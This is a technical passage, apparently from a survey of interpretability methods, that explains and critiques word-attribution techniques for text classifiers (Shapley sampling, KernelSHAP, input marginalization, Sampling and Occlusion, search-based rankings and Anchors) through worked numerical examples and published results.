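The exact calculation needs the full table of outputs, which is too large for a text of ordinary length. Permutation sampling estimates the values from a limited number of random orders. In the example, adding the words in the order moving, the, superb, film takes the output from 0.50 to 0.85, then to 0.15 for "the moving", then to 0.95, where it stays. The scores for this order are therefore 0.35 for "moving", −0.70 for "the", 0.80 for "superb" and 0 for "film". The order superb, film, moving, the gives 0.40 for "superb", 0.05 for "moving" and 0 for the other two. Averaging the two orders gives 0.60 for "superb", 0.20 for "moving", −0.35 for "the" and 0 for "film". These estimates add up to 0.45, as they would after any number of orders, so the correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Here they are still far from the true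 values.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this approach works well for small or nearly linear models, but that regression gives much more accurate estimates for non-linear ones. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is the regression version. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs on random fragments. It differs in the weights, which for a fragment $S$ are

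$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

For the empty text and the full text, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must match both outputs exactly. In practice, the regression imposes this as two constraints. In the example, the intercept must be 0.50 and the four coefficients must add up to 0.45. Of the other 14 fragments, those with one or three words get a weight of 1/4 each, and those with two words get 1/8 each. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the fragments with these weights, and without a penalty for complexity, returns the Shapley values.

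KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so "moving" on its own gets the same weight as "the superb moving". LIME at its default width gives the longer fragment 6.4 times as much weight as the shorter one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one instance of a general procedure that approximates a model with a simpler one over a chosen distribution of perturbed inputs. On this view, we cannot determine mathematically whether LIME or KernelSHAP is right, because they approximate the model over different sets of texts. LIME's weights depend on how close a fragment is to the original text, whereas KernelSHAP's follow from the conditions on the scores. Neither set of weights reflects how likely a fragment is to occur in real writing.

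For longer texts, KernelSHAP samples fragments with probabilities proportional to these weights. Covert and Lee proved that its estimates converge to the Shapley values, but could not prove that they are unbiased (correct on average) for a finite sample. They therefore derived an unbiased version and compared the two over 250 runs on one prediction from census data. The original had almost no bias and much less random error, so they recommend using the original. They also propose pairing each sampled fragment with its complement, so that if the model is tested on "the moving", it is also tested on "superb film". They found that this sped up convergence.

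Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, describe KernelSHAP as more efficient than permutation sampling because it scores all words at once and can run in parallel. They still use permutation sampling for their reference scores because they judged it the most stable estimator across random seeds.

### The case for averaging

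Averaging gives credit to redundant words. In the sentence with three interchangeable adjectives, leave-one-out gives each adjective zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.15, because each adjective is added before the other two in some orderings. In the four-word text, the Shapley values of "superb" and "moving" add up to 0.45, which is exactly how far the output falls when both words are removed. Their leave-one-out scores don't add up to this amount. Shapley values don't always predict the effect of joint deletions this well, but they always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and the empty text, so they explain better than leave-one-out scores why the model returned 0.95 and not 0.50.

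Averaging also reduces the effect of a single odd output. If the classifier had returned 0.85 for "the moving", as it does for the other fragments with "moving" and without "superb", the Shapley values would be 0.25 for "superb", 0.20 for "moving" and zero for the other two words. The actual output is 0.70 lower, but it shifts each of the four values by only 0.058, because it affects each word through only one of eight partial contexts, which has a weight of 1/12. "Superb" and "film" gain 0.058 each because adding either word to "the moving" brings the score back up, and "the" and "moving" lose 0.058 each.

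This protection can be much stronger in longer texts. If the freak fragment contained about half the words of a 19-word sentence, less than 1/800,000 of the error would reach any word's Shapley value. Protection is weaker for fragments close to the full text or the empty one, which have larger weights, but it can still help. Suppose the model gave "the moving film" a score of 0.15 instead of 0.85. The leave-one-out score of "superb" would rise by 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80, while its Shapley value would rise by 0.175.

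Averaging dampens the effect of a strange fragment but does not remove it. In the example, the fragment "the moving" lowers the score of "moving" by more than a quarter from the 0.20 it would otherwise have had, and it gives "film" a positive score. Leave-one-out avoids this particular error completely. The amount of dampening also depends on the weights. At LIME's default width, the same fragment raises the coefficient of "film" from 0.023 to 0.138, which is about twice the shift in its Shapley value and enough to put "film" above "moving". These figures are for the exact averages. In a small sample that includes "the moving", the fragment can carry far more weight, as it did in the two sampled orders above.

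### Objections to the average

An average may not match a word's effect in any context. "Moving" contributes 0.35, 0.05 or −0.35, depending on the context, but its Shapley value is 0.142. As an estimate of the effect of deleting "moving" from the actual text, 0.142 is nearly three times too large. Defenders can reply that the Shapley value was never meant to predict a single deletion. It divides up the total change, and a fair share of a joint effect need not equal any individual effect. This is a good reply if the reader knows what the score measures. A highlighted word in a user interface rarely comes with that information, and people may well read the score as the effect of removing the word.

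Averaging also hides interactions between words. A second classifier could start at 0.50 and add 0.308 for "superb", 0.142 for "moving" and 0.058 for "film", and subtract 0.058 for "the". Its words don't interact, but it has the same Shapley values as the invented classifier. Deleting "superb" from the full text lowers its output by 0.308, compared with 0.10 for the invented classifier, and the Shapley values don't show this difference.

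One partial remedy is to report how well the scores fit the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even near the text. They suggest using the altered texts to estimate how well the explanation fits, and showing that estimate to the user. In the example, the Shapley values predict 0.58 for "the moving", where the classifier returns 0.15, and 0.64 for "the moving film", where it returns 0.85. From errors this large, a reader could tell that the words interact, but not which ones or how.

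The most serious objection for text models is that the fragments are usually broken text. LIME deletes about half the distinct words on average, and the typical partial context in a Shapley calculation contains half of the other words. Few such fragments are sentences anyone would write. Averaging dampens isolated odd outputs, since each has a small weight, but it doesn't dampen an effect that all the fragments share. Suppose a classifier lowered its output by 0.20 whenever a text had at most half of its words left. The output for the empty text would then be 0.30, and the total to divide would grow from 0.45 to 0.65. Each of the four words, including "the" and "film", would gain 0.05 merely for making the text longer.

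A narrower LIME kernel would put more weight on nearly complete texts, but it would also bring the scores closer to leave-one-out, which misses redundancy between words, and the theory of Mardaoui and Garreau suggests that it would need more samples. Another response is to change what replaces the missing words. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and use padding tokens, which keep the text's length but not its meaning. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that how to define a feature's absence is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method and the source of much of the disagreement between attributions. The conditions that define the Shapley value leave this choice open, so two analysts can both compute exact Shapley values for the same text and get different rankings. Broken text also affects deletion-based tests of faithfulness, so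 switching to a method that scores better on them would not necessarily solve the problem.

### The impossibility theorems

There are limits to what one can infer from an average, even with perfectly natural inputs and no sampling error. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows that, for moderately rich classes of models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses their scores to infer how a model behaves. Neural networks easily meet the richness condition. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the latter of which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The result covers inferences about how the output responds to changes near the input, whether the model relies on a spurious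 feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision.

A model with a single numerical input shows how this can happen. Completeness requires its only score to equal the output minus the baseline. Two models can give the same output at the input and have the same baseline, even though one model's output rises as the input increases and the other's falls. Their scores are then identical, so the score can't indicate which way the output would move. Linearity allows a similar argument for models with many inputs.

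The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous or take many values, and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain such pairs. Word deletion fits the first assumption poorly, since each word is either present or absent. For a one-word text, the Shapley value is the output with the word minus the output without it, which is exactly the effect of deleting it. So the theorem doesn't transfer directly to Shapley values for deletions. It seems more relevant when thousands of other words could replace a word. Deletion still has a weaker version of the problem, though, as in the example of the two classifiers with identical Shapley values.

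The result also concerns what can happen for some models in a class, so it doesn't show that Shapley values are uninformative about a particular trained classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, not text. Leave-one-out and LIME in its usual form fall outside the theorem because their scores are not complete (LIME's coefficients in the example add up to 0.588, not 0.45), but that doesn't make either method reliable for these inferences. The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

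One response is to drop completeness, the requirement that the scores account for the whole change in the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls this requirement overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts from very simple models whose explanations seem clear, and adds those explanations together to explain a complicated model. Dropping completeness gives up one of the main arguments for Shapley values.

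Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to learn about the model, then testing it directly with repeated runs, which they find can do better than complex attribution methods. In the example, a single run on "the film" shows how deleting both adjectives affects the model's output. This works well when the question concerns a few specific changes. It helps less when someone has a long text and doesn't yet know which words to test.

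## Averaging over replacement words and surrounding text

LIME and Shapley values average over fragments that few people would write. Other methods average over texts that stay close to ordinary language. Input marginalization and occlusion with a language model replace the scored word with different words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Sampling and Occlusion keeps the scored word and changes the words around it. These averages measure different things, and their scores can have opposite signs.

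### Varying the word in the gap

Kim and colleagues introduced input marginalization in 2020, and Harbecke and Alt published nearly the same idea that year as occlusion with a language model, or OLM. Both methods modify leave-one-out. Where leave-one-out uses the output for the shortened text, they use an expected output over possible fillers:

$$\bar f_i(x)=\sum_{w} p(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{\setminus i},w).$$

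Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with a gap at position $i$, $f(x_{\setminus i},w)$ is the classifier's output with the word $w$ in the gap, and $p$ is the likelihood that a language model assigns to $w$ given the rest of the text. Both papers get $p$ from BERT. Harbecke and Alt's score is $f(x)-\bar f_i(x)$, and Kim and colleagues take the same difference in log-odds.

Suppose BERT predicts three words for the position of "superb" in "the superb moving film": "very" with likelihood 0.6, "slow" with 0.3 and "superb" itself with 0.1. If the invented classifier returns 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95 for the three texts, the expected output is 0.725, and "superb" scores 0.95 − 0.725 = 0.225. Plain deletion gave it 0.10. The score is higher here because "the slow moving film" is a worse review than "the moving film".

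Unlikely replacement words get little weight, so the average depends mostly on fluent texts. Kim and colleagues tested the effect on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences in which people also labeled the sentiment of individual words. Neutral words should contribute little to the prediction. Over 500 explanations, the average score of neutral words was 0.175 when zero vectors replaced the removed words and 0.053 with input marginalization.

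BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and computing the full sum means running the classifier once for each. Kim and colleagues skip fillers with a likelihood below 0.00001. That leaves 791 per word on average, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. Raising the threshold to 0.001 leaves 33 per word and lowers the correlation to 0.993. A 19-word sentence then takes about 630 runs, compared with 20 for leave-one-out. Harbecke and Alt instead draw 100 fillers per word at random. They also report the standard deviation of the outputs, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of which word is there.

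Harbecke and Alt's main example is the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly labelled negative. Of the seven scoring methods they compared, only their own two gave "forced" a high score, because some replacements changed the prediction sharply. Replacing it with "warm", "beautiful" or "sweet" dropped the probability of "negative" below 0.001, while "cold" and "old" left it at about 1. Harbecke and Alt say the other methods fail to capture this variation. But "warm" is a word of praise, so part of the score for "forced" comes from the effect of adding "warm". This kind of score always depends on both the original word and its likely substitutes, and readers can't separate the two effects without seeing the substitutes.

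### Substitutes that hide a word's effect

The comparison can also make an important word look unimportant. If the likely fillers for "superb" were "excellent", "wonderful" and "brilliant", the expected output would stay near 0.95 and "superb" would score almost zero. That score correctly reflects how little the choice of "superb" over its synonyms matters, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on a word of praise in that position.

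The likeliest filler is often the original word itself. Let $q$ be its likelihood and $m$ the average output over all the other fillers, weighted by likelihood. The expected output is then $q f(x)+(1-q)m$, and the score in probabilities is

$$f(x)-\bar f_i(x)=(1-q)\,(f(x)-m).$$

The score can't be larger than $1-q$, however strongly the classifier depends on the word. In the example, $q$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.70. If BERT had given "superb" a likelihood of 0.9 and kept the other two in proportion, the score would have been 0.025 rather than 0.225 for the same classifier.

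*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens in practice. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" and "stone" likelihoods of about 0.98 each, and both words score near zero. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times and both scores stayed near zero each time, so the score for words this predictable barely depends on the classifier.

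A word that BERT can easily predict from context may still be the word the classifier responds to, as "hot" may be in "hot air balloons". This weakens one defence of giving predictable words low scores, which is that they add little to what the context already supplies. Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information a word adds, and Sengupta and colleagues make a similar case for giving redundant passages low scores.

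The experimental evidence for input marginalization is weaker than it first appeared, because each test favoured the method that removes words in the same way as the test. Kim and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and recorded how fast the output fell. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization and 0.528 for zero vectors. Pham and colleagues reproduced this advantage but pointed out that the test and the method both use BERT to replace words. When they deleted the words instead, input marginalization came last of four methods on SST-2, with 0.473 compared with 0.424 for leave-one-out by deletion.

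Pham and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked words from the training texts and retrained the classifier. A better ranking lowers the new classifier's accuracy more. When a tenth of the words were removed, accuracy was 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalization, a small but significant advantage for leave-one-out. The difference was not significant at higher proportions or when BERT replaced the words. They conclude that there is no evidence that input marginalization is better than leave-one-out. One reason they give is that deleting a single word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy, so fluent replacements can make little difference. Replacements matter more when many words are missing. Replacing the words LIME deletes with BERT's top suggestions consistently improved LIME on the retraining tests, but not its agreement with words that people had highlighted.

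The choice of language model also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier was the same. They count this as an improvement because neither word should matter much for sentiment. But this argument relies on plausibility, and the classifier might really react to "film". The scores may also have fallen because a model trained on film reviews probably finds "film" easier to predict, and the formula above shrinks the score of any word that is easy to predict.

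Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task, and sometimes ungrammatical ones. Fluency may not be the right goal, since Hase and colleagues found that mask tokens disturb models less than sampled words do.

### Varying the words around it

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) wanted instead to show how a model combines words into phrases, as with negation. Measuring what a combination adds requires knowing what each part contributes on its own, so a part's score shouldn't depend on the words next to it. They call such a score context-independent importance and define it as the average change in the model's score when a phrase is removed, over all the texts in which the phrase could occur.

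Nobody can run the model on all those texts, and a long phrase may never recur in the training data. Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC, approximates the average for a phrase $p$, which can be a single word:

1. Blank out the $N$ words next to the phrase and leave the rest of the text alone.
2. Let a language model write new words there, given the phrase and the rest of the text.
3. Run the classifier on the new text, then run it again with padding tokens in place of the phrase, and take the difference.
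4. Repeat this $K$ times and average the differences.

In symbols, with $x^{(k)}$ for the text with its $k$-th set of new neighbours and $s$ for the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability,

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s(x^{(k)})-s(x^{(k)}\setminus p)\right].$$

With $N=0$, the neighbours never change, so the formula reduces to ordinary occlusion. Jin and colleagues used $N=10$ and $K=20$, so each phrase takes 40 runs.

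Suppose a classifier gives praise a positive raw score and criticism a negative one, and the text is "not interesting". The language model proposes four words to go before "interesting", including the original "not".

| Neighbour | Score with "interesting" | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 1.6 | 0.1 | +1.5 |
| quite | 1.2 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| not | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| always | 1.4 | 0.1 | +1.3 |

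The leave-one-out score of "interesting" is −0.8, because "not interesting" is more negative than "not" alone. The mean of the four differences is +0.8. Both are correct, since the leave-one-out score measures the word's effect in this sentence, while the mean reflects what the classifier has learned about the word, which it usually treats as praise. A Shapley value couldn't supply the mean, because it is computed only by removing words from the original text, so "interesting" never appears after "very".

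Context-independent scores can also be used to calculate the effect of combining words. Suppose "not" has an average score of −0.6, the other word in a two-word phrase has a score of +0.8, and the whole phrase has a score of −1.3. The two words' scores add up to +0.2, so combining them contributes a further −1.5. This is the effect of the negation, which a list of one score per word can't show. Jin and colleagues display such scores for words, phrases and the full sentence as a tree.

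### Results for Sampling and Occlusion

Jin and colleagues tested SOC on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They used two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and Yelp reviews, and TACRED, where the task is to identify the relation between two entities in a sentence. For single words, they measured the correlation between each method's scores and the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order. For phrases, they used the sentiment ratings that people had given to the phrases in SST-2. These are the correlations for BERT:

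| Method | SST-2 words | SST-2 phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| GradSHAP (gradients with SHAP) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Contexts taken from the training texts | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

SOC beat occlusion on every dataset with both types of model, though the margin was smaller for the LSTM on SST-2 words (0.72 compared with 0.65). Real contexts from the training texts did better than SOC on words in four of the six comparisons. They did worse on phrases because most long phrases don't recur.

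Feeding a phrase to the model alone is a quick way to score it without its context, and this worked fairly well for the LSTMs. Jin and colleagues then trained another LSTM after adding isolated words with reversed labels to the training data. It was as accurate as the original on full sentences, but the correlation for words fed in alone dropped to −0.38. SOC's correlation stayed above 0.60 because SOC never feeds the model a word by itself.

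These correlations support the claim that SOC estimates a word's general effect well, but they don't show that it is more faithful than occlusion for a particular prediction. The linear model gives each word the same coefficient wherever it occurs, so comparing scores with those coefficients favours methods that ignore context over occlusion, which reflects it. The phrase ratings come from people, so agreement with them measures plausibility. SOC's inputs also aren't fully natural, because padding tokens still replace the removed phrase. Jin and colleagues suggested sampling a replacement for the phrase from a language model as well, which would combine both kinds of average, but found no evidence that it helped.

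Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, instead require word scores to depend on context. They used a method that learns which words it can mask without changing the prediction, and found that the scores of most frequent words varied strongly between sentences, which a context-independent score would average away.

### Checking a decision and finding a learned bias

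When a hate-speech filter blocks someone's post, that person needs to know which words in the post caused the block, and an average over other contexts could mislead them. The filter's developer may instead want to know whether the filter reacts to the word "Muslim" wherever the word appears. An average over contexts is better for this purpose, because a single wrongly blocked post could be a fluke.

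Kennedy, Jin and colleagues used SOC for this second purpose in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and averaged the SOC scores of each word over the test posts. "Jews", "Muslim", "Islam" and "Mexican" were among the 20 words that pushed the classifier most strongly towards "hate", alongside slurs. The classifier also labelled a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech.

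They then used the scores to correct the classifier. SOC scores are differentiable when the classifier is, so training can include a penalty on them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual training loss, $S$ is a list of 25 group names and related words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words and assumed that none were hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment on slower hardware. The table gives the averages from both, with $\alpha=0.1$ for the two penalties. F1 combines precision and recall on the Gab test posts, and accuracy is the percentage of news articles that the classifier correctly let through.

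| Training | F1, original | News accuracy, original | F1, repeat | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on occlusion scores | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on SOC scores | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

Removing the listed words prevents many false alarms but makes the classifier worse at finding hate speech. The SOC penalty reduced false alarms and improved detection. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this is because SOC scores leave out the effects of combining a word with its context. Penalising these scores discourages the classifier from reacting to a listed word alone, but it can still learn that the word next to an insult is hateful. With $\alpha=1$, the original experiment reached 90.1% on the news articles and an F1 of 66.7, both better than with the occlusion penalty.

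The differences are modest compared with the variation between training runs. The F1 of BERT alone had a standard deviation of 3.1 points in the original and 7.1 in the repeat. Purohit and colleagues got lower values for SOC on Gab, but both improvements were in the same direction. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the SOC penalty with $\alpha=1$ raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. Purohit and colleagues say they reproduced this improvement, but their figures show a slight fall, from 91.9% to 90.9%. They also added a Twitter dataset, on which the occlusion penalty had a higher F1 than SOC (69.1 compared with 66.4). The case for penalising the scores of group names is therefore fairly good, but there is little evidence that it works because of averaging over contexts.

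In this kind of audit, a group name can lead the language model to generate hateful words around it, as Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A good classifier will then correctly label the text as hate speech, and the name will seem to be the cause. SOC is less exposed to this problem than a method that uses only the final label, because it subtracts the classifier's output for the same neighbours without the name. But it still measures the name's effect mostly in contexts to which the language model assigns high probability, and for a model trained on Gab, these may include hateful ones.

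Balkır and colleagues deal with this by training their language model only on posts labelled neutral. They also report two scores for each word. Necessity is how often the prediction changes when the word changes, and sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when the word remains and the words around it change. In "I hate women", a good classifier should give "women" fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, and low sufficiency, since mentioning women isn't hateful. They expected high sufficiency to go with false positives on harmless mentions of a group, and low necessity to go with false positives on abuse aimed at things like cauliflower. They report that the two scores did correspond to different kinds of false positives. One drawback of the neutral language model is that someone has to label the posts first, and any bias in those labels can affect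 the scores.

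## Searching for the ranking that scores best on a test

Leave-one-out and the averaging methods each score words according to an idea of what importance means. Researchers then check the scores with tests such as comprehensiveness. Search methods instead look for the ranking or set of words that scores best on such a test, and return it as the explanation.

### The argument for optimising the test

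If a high test score is the evidence that an explanation is good, Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would compute explanations on some other principle and then score them, instead of searching for the ranking that scores best. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the text, the ranking and the model's outputs, so anyone who can run the test on one ranking can run it on many and keep the best.

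For a text $x$ of $L$ words, let $e$ be a list of $L$ scores and $m$ a test on which higher is better. An attribution $e^*$ solves the test if

$$m(x,e^*)\ge m(x,e)\quad\text{for all } e\in\mathbb{R}^L.$$

Zhou and Shah call this property of tests "solvability", meaning that one can define an explanation as whatever scores highest on a given test and then search for it.

Someone who rejects the winning ranking because it looks wrong has a reason to doubt the test, and therefore also the published comparisons in which LIME or another method won on it. But they can consistently reject the ranking and still accept the test. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise it directly, so a test may compare attributions fairly until someone designs them to pass it.

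Zhou and Shah consider two ways this could happen. The search might exploit the particular formula and do badly on closely related tests. It might also exploit the model by finding a word whose removal changes the output drastically in one fragment but hardly at all in others. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) give separate evidence that the scores can rise for the wrong reasons. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, they greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

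### How the beam search works

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have two properties that make the search manageable. They are value-agnostic, which means they depend only on the order of the scores, so a text of $L$ words has at most $L!$ different results. They are also additive. Each is a sum with one term per step, and the term for step $l$ depends only on the $l$ top-ranked words. A program can therefore compare unfinished rankings, because the first three words, for example, determine the first three terms.

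Zhou and Shah combine the two tests by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The output for the full text cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left(f(\hat{x}^{(l)})-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\right),$$

where, as before, $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ keeps only the $l$ top-ranked words and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ removes them. A good ranking makes the first output high and the second low at every step. The search for it runs as follows:

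1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking on the current list by one word, trying each word it does not yet contain.
3. Add up the terms so far for each extended ranking, and keep the best $B$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings contain all the words, then take the best one.
5. Convert the ranking to scores from $L$ down to 1, and subtract a constant from all of them so that their signs agree as far as possible with the signs of the leave-one-out scores.

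The last step allows for words that count against the prediction, such as "cursory" in a review that calls a film "truly innovative although slightly cursory". When the beam size $B$ is 1, the procedure is a greedy search, which takes the best next word at each step without revising earlier choices. Zhou and Shah used $B=100$ in their main experiments.

For a 19-word sentence, greedy search tries 190 extensions. Each needs two outputs, so the search takes at most 380 runs of the model. A beam of 100 tries about 15,700 extensions and takes at most 31,000 runs. Storing results reduces these numbers, because different orders of the same words lead to the same fragments. For the same reason, the exact optimum can be found from the outputs for the 524,288 possible selections of words, without testing all $1.2\times10^{17}$ orders separately, but 524,288 is still far too many for routine use. Zhou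 and Shah argue that beam search's longer running time is acceptable because people use explanations mostly for debugging and auditing, where they can wait.

For tests that have no partial sums, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, which tries to improve a complete ranking through random changes and sometimes accepts a worse ranking, especially early in the search.

### Greedy search on the four-word example

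The next table follows a greedy search on "the superb moving film". At each step the search picks the candidate with the largest difference.

| Step | Top-ranked words | Output with only these | Output without these | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **superb** | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 1 | moving | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 1 | the | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 1 | film | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
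| 2 | **superb, film** | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 2 | superb, moving | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 2 | superb, the | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 3 | **superb, film, moving** | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 3 | superb, film, the | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The search returns the ranking "superb, film, moving, the", which has a comprehensiveness of 0.36 and a sufficiency of 0.11. The natural ranking, "superb, moving, film, the", has 0.29 and 0.10. The search therefore raises the difference between the two measures from 0.19 to 0.25. A wider beam would return the same ranking, because it is the best of all 24 possible rankings.

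"Film" comes second only because the model returns an odd 0.15 for "the moving", the fragment left after removing "film" and "superb" together. If the model returned 0.85, as it does for the other fragments of this kind, "superb, film" would score 0.05 at the second step and "moving" would take second place. The search is working correctly, since the test counts that fragment. But "film" usually adds nothing, and a reader who saw it ranked above "moving" would misunderstand how the classifier treats this review. The Shapley values give this fragment little weight, so they keep "film" in third place.

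An invented example can show only that this is possible. How often it happens depends on how common such fragments are for real models and how much one fragment can gain in a longer text, where each step makes up a smaller share of the total.

The example also shows that the two halves of the target can conflict. The new ranking has the best possible comprehensiveness but slightly worse sufficiency than the natural ranking. No ranking of these four words is best on both tests, so the result depends on giving them equal weight.

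### Parallel Local Search

Hase and colleagues search for sets of words instead of a full ranking. They fix the proportion of words to keep or remove, look for the best set of that size, and repeat this for each proportion in the test. They also optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately. Their best-performing algorithm is Parallel Local Search:

1. Draw a random set of the required size and compute its test score.
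2. Propose a neighbouring set, which differs by one swap between a word inside the set and a word outside it. If the search has already seen that set, keep making random swaps until an unseen one turns up.
3. Compute the score of the proposed set, and move there only if it is better than the current one.
4. Continue until the run has used 100 passes through the model.

Ten such runs proceed in parallel from different starting sets, for a total of 1,000 passes per explanation. Several starting points help because a single run can get stuck at a set that no single swap improves, even if a much better set exists. The runs share a list of sets already tested, so none is tested twice. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing but preferred to accept only swaps that improve the score. They remove words by blocking attention positions rather than deleting the words.

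In a ranking, the top three words always include the top two, but the best set of three words may not contain the best set of two. Searching each size separately avoids this restriction, but the explanation may be harder to read because a word can enter at one size and disappear at the next.

Separate targets can also produce two explanations for one prediction. In the four-word example with half the words selected, "superb" and "moving" have the best sufficiency, together returning 0.95. The best comprehensiveness comes from selecting "superb" and "film", whose removal leaves "the moving". Parallel Local Search would soon find both pairs, since there are only six.

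Hase and colleagues compared the search strategy with random search to check that the strategy itself was useful. Random search runs the same number of passes on random sets and keeps the best. This baseline is sensible because any method that tries 1,000 sets and keeps the one that scores best on the test has an advantage over a method that never uses the test.

### Anchors

A search can also optimize an average. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a small set of words that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the text contains. In its example, a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and the set "not", "bad" is an anchor because sentences that contain both words nearly always get the same label. A LIME explanation might give "not" a positive score, and a reader could wrongly expect "not" to be positive in other reviews. An anchor applies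 only when all of its words are present, so the reader knows when to use it.

The precision of a word set $A$ is the proportion of altered texts containing $A$ that keep the original label:

$$\text{precision}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\right].$$

Here $f$ returns a label, not a probability, and $\mathcal{D}(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of altered texts in which the words of $A$ stay fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues replace other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. They require a precision of at least 0.95. If several sets qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, the probability that a randomly altered text contains the whole set.

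Precision is a mean over sampled contexts, as in an averaging method, but a search chooses the words. The search starts with the empty set and adds one word at a time, keeping a beam of ten candidates. To compare candidates, the program repeatedly samples texts for the one that looks best and for the rival that could still turn out to be better, until it can separate them to within a set tolerance. The closer the candidates are, the more runs this takes.

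The original algorithm computes coverage, but the default software selects the shortest anchor instead because coverage can be slow to compute, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023). *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) reports that maximizing coverage and minimizing anchor length are equivalent under the software's sampling scheme, which treats words as independent. Each word added to an anchor therefore makes a sample less likely to contain all of the anchor's words. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to reduce computation time by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

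In the four-word example, suppose the altered texts delete each word outside the set with probability one half. All eight selections that contain "superb" return at least 0.90, so "superb" alone is an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. "Moving" alone is not an anchor because the fragment "the moving" gets a negative label, which lowers the precision to 7/8, below the required 0.95. Adding "film" rules out that fragment and produces a second anchor, "moving film", but its coverage is only one quarter. Anchors would therefore return "superb", which has the higher coverage. Averaging keeps the fragment "the moving" from promoting "film" in this case, but the threshold is so strict that one negative label in eight contexts is enough to disqualify a word.

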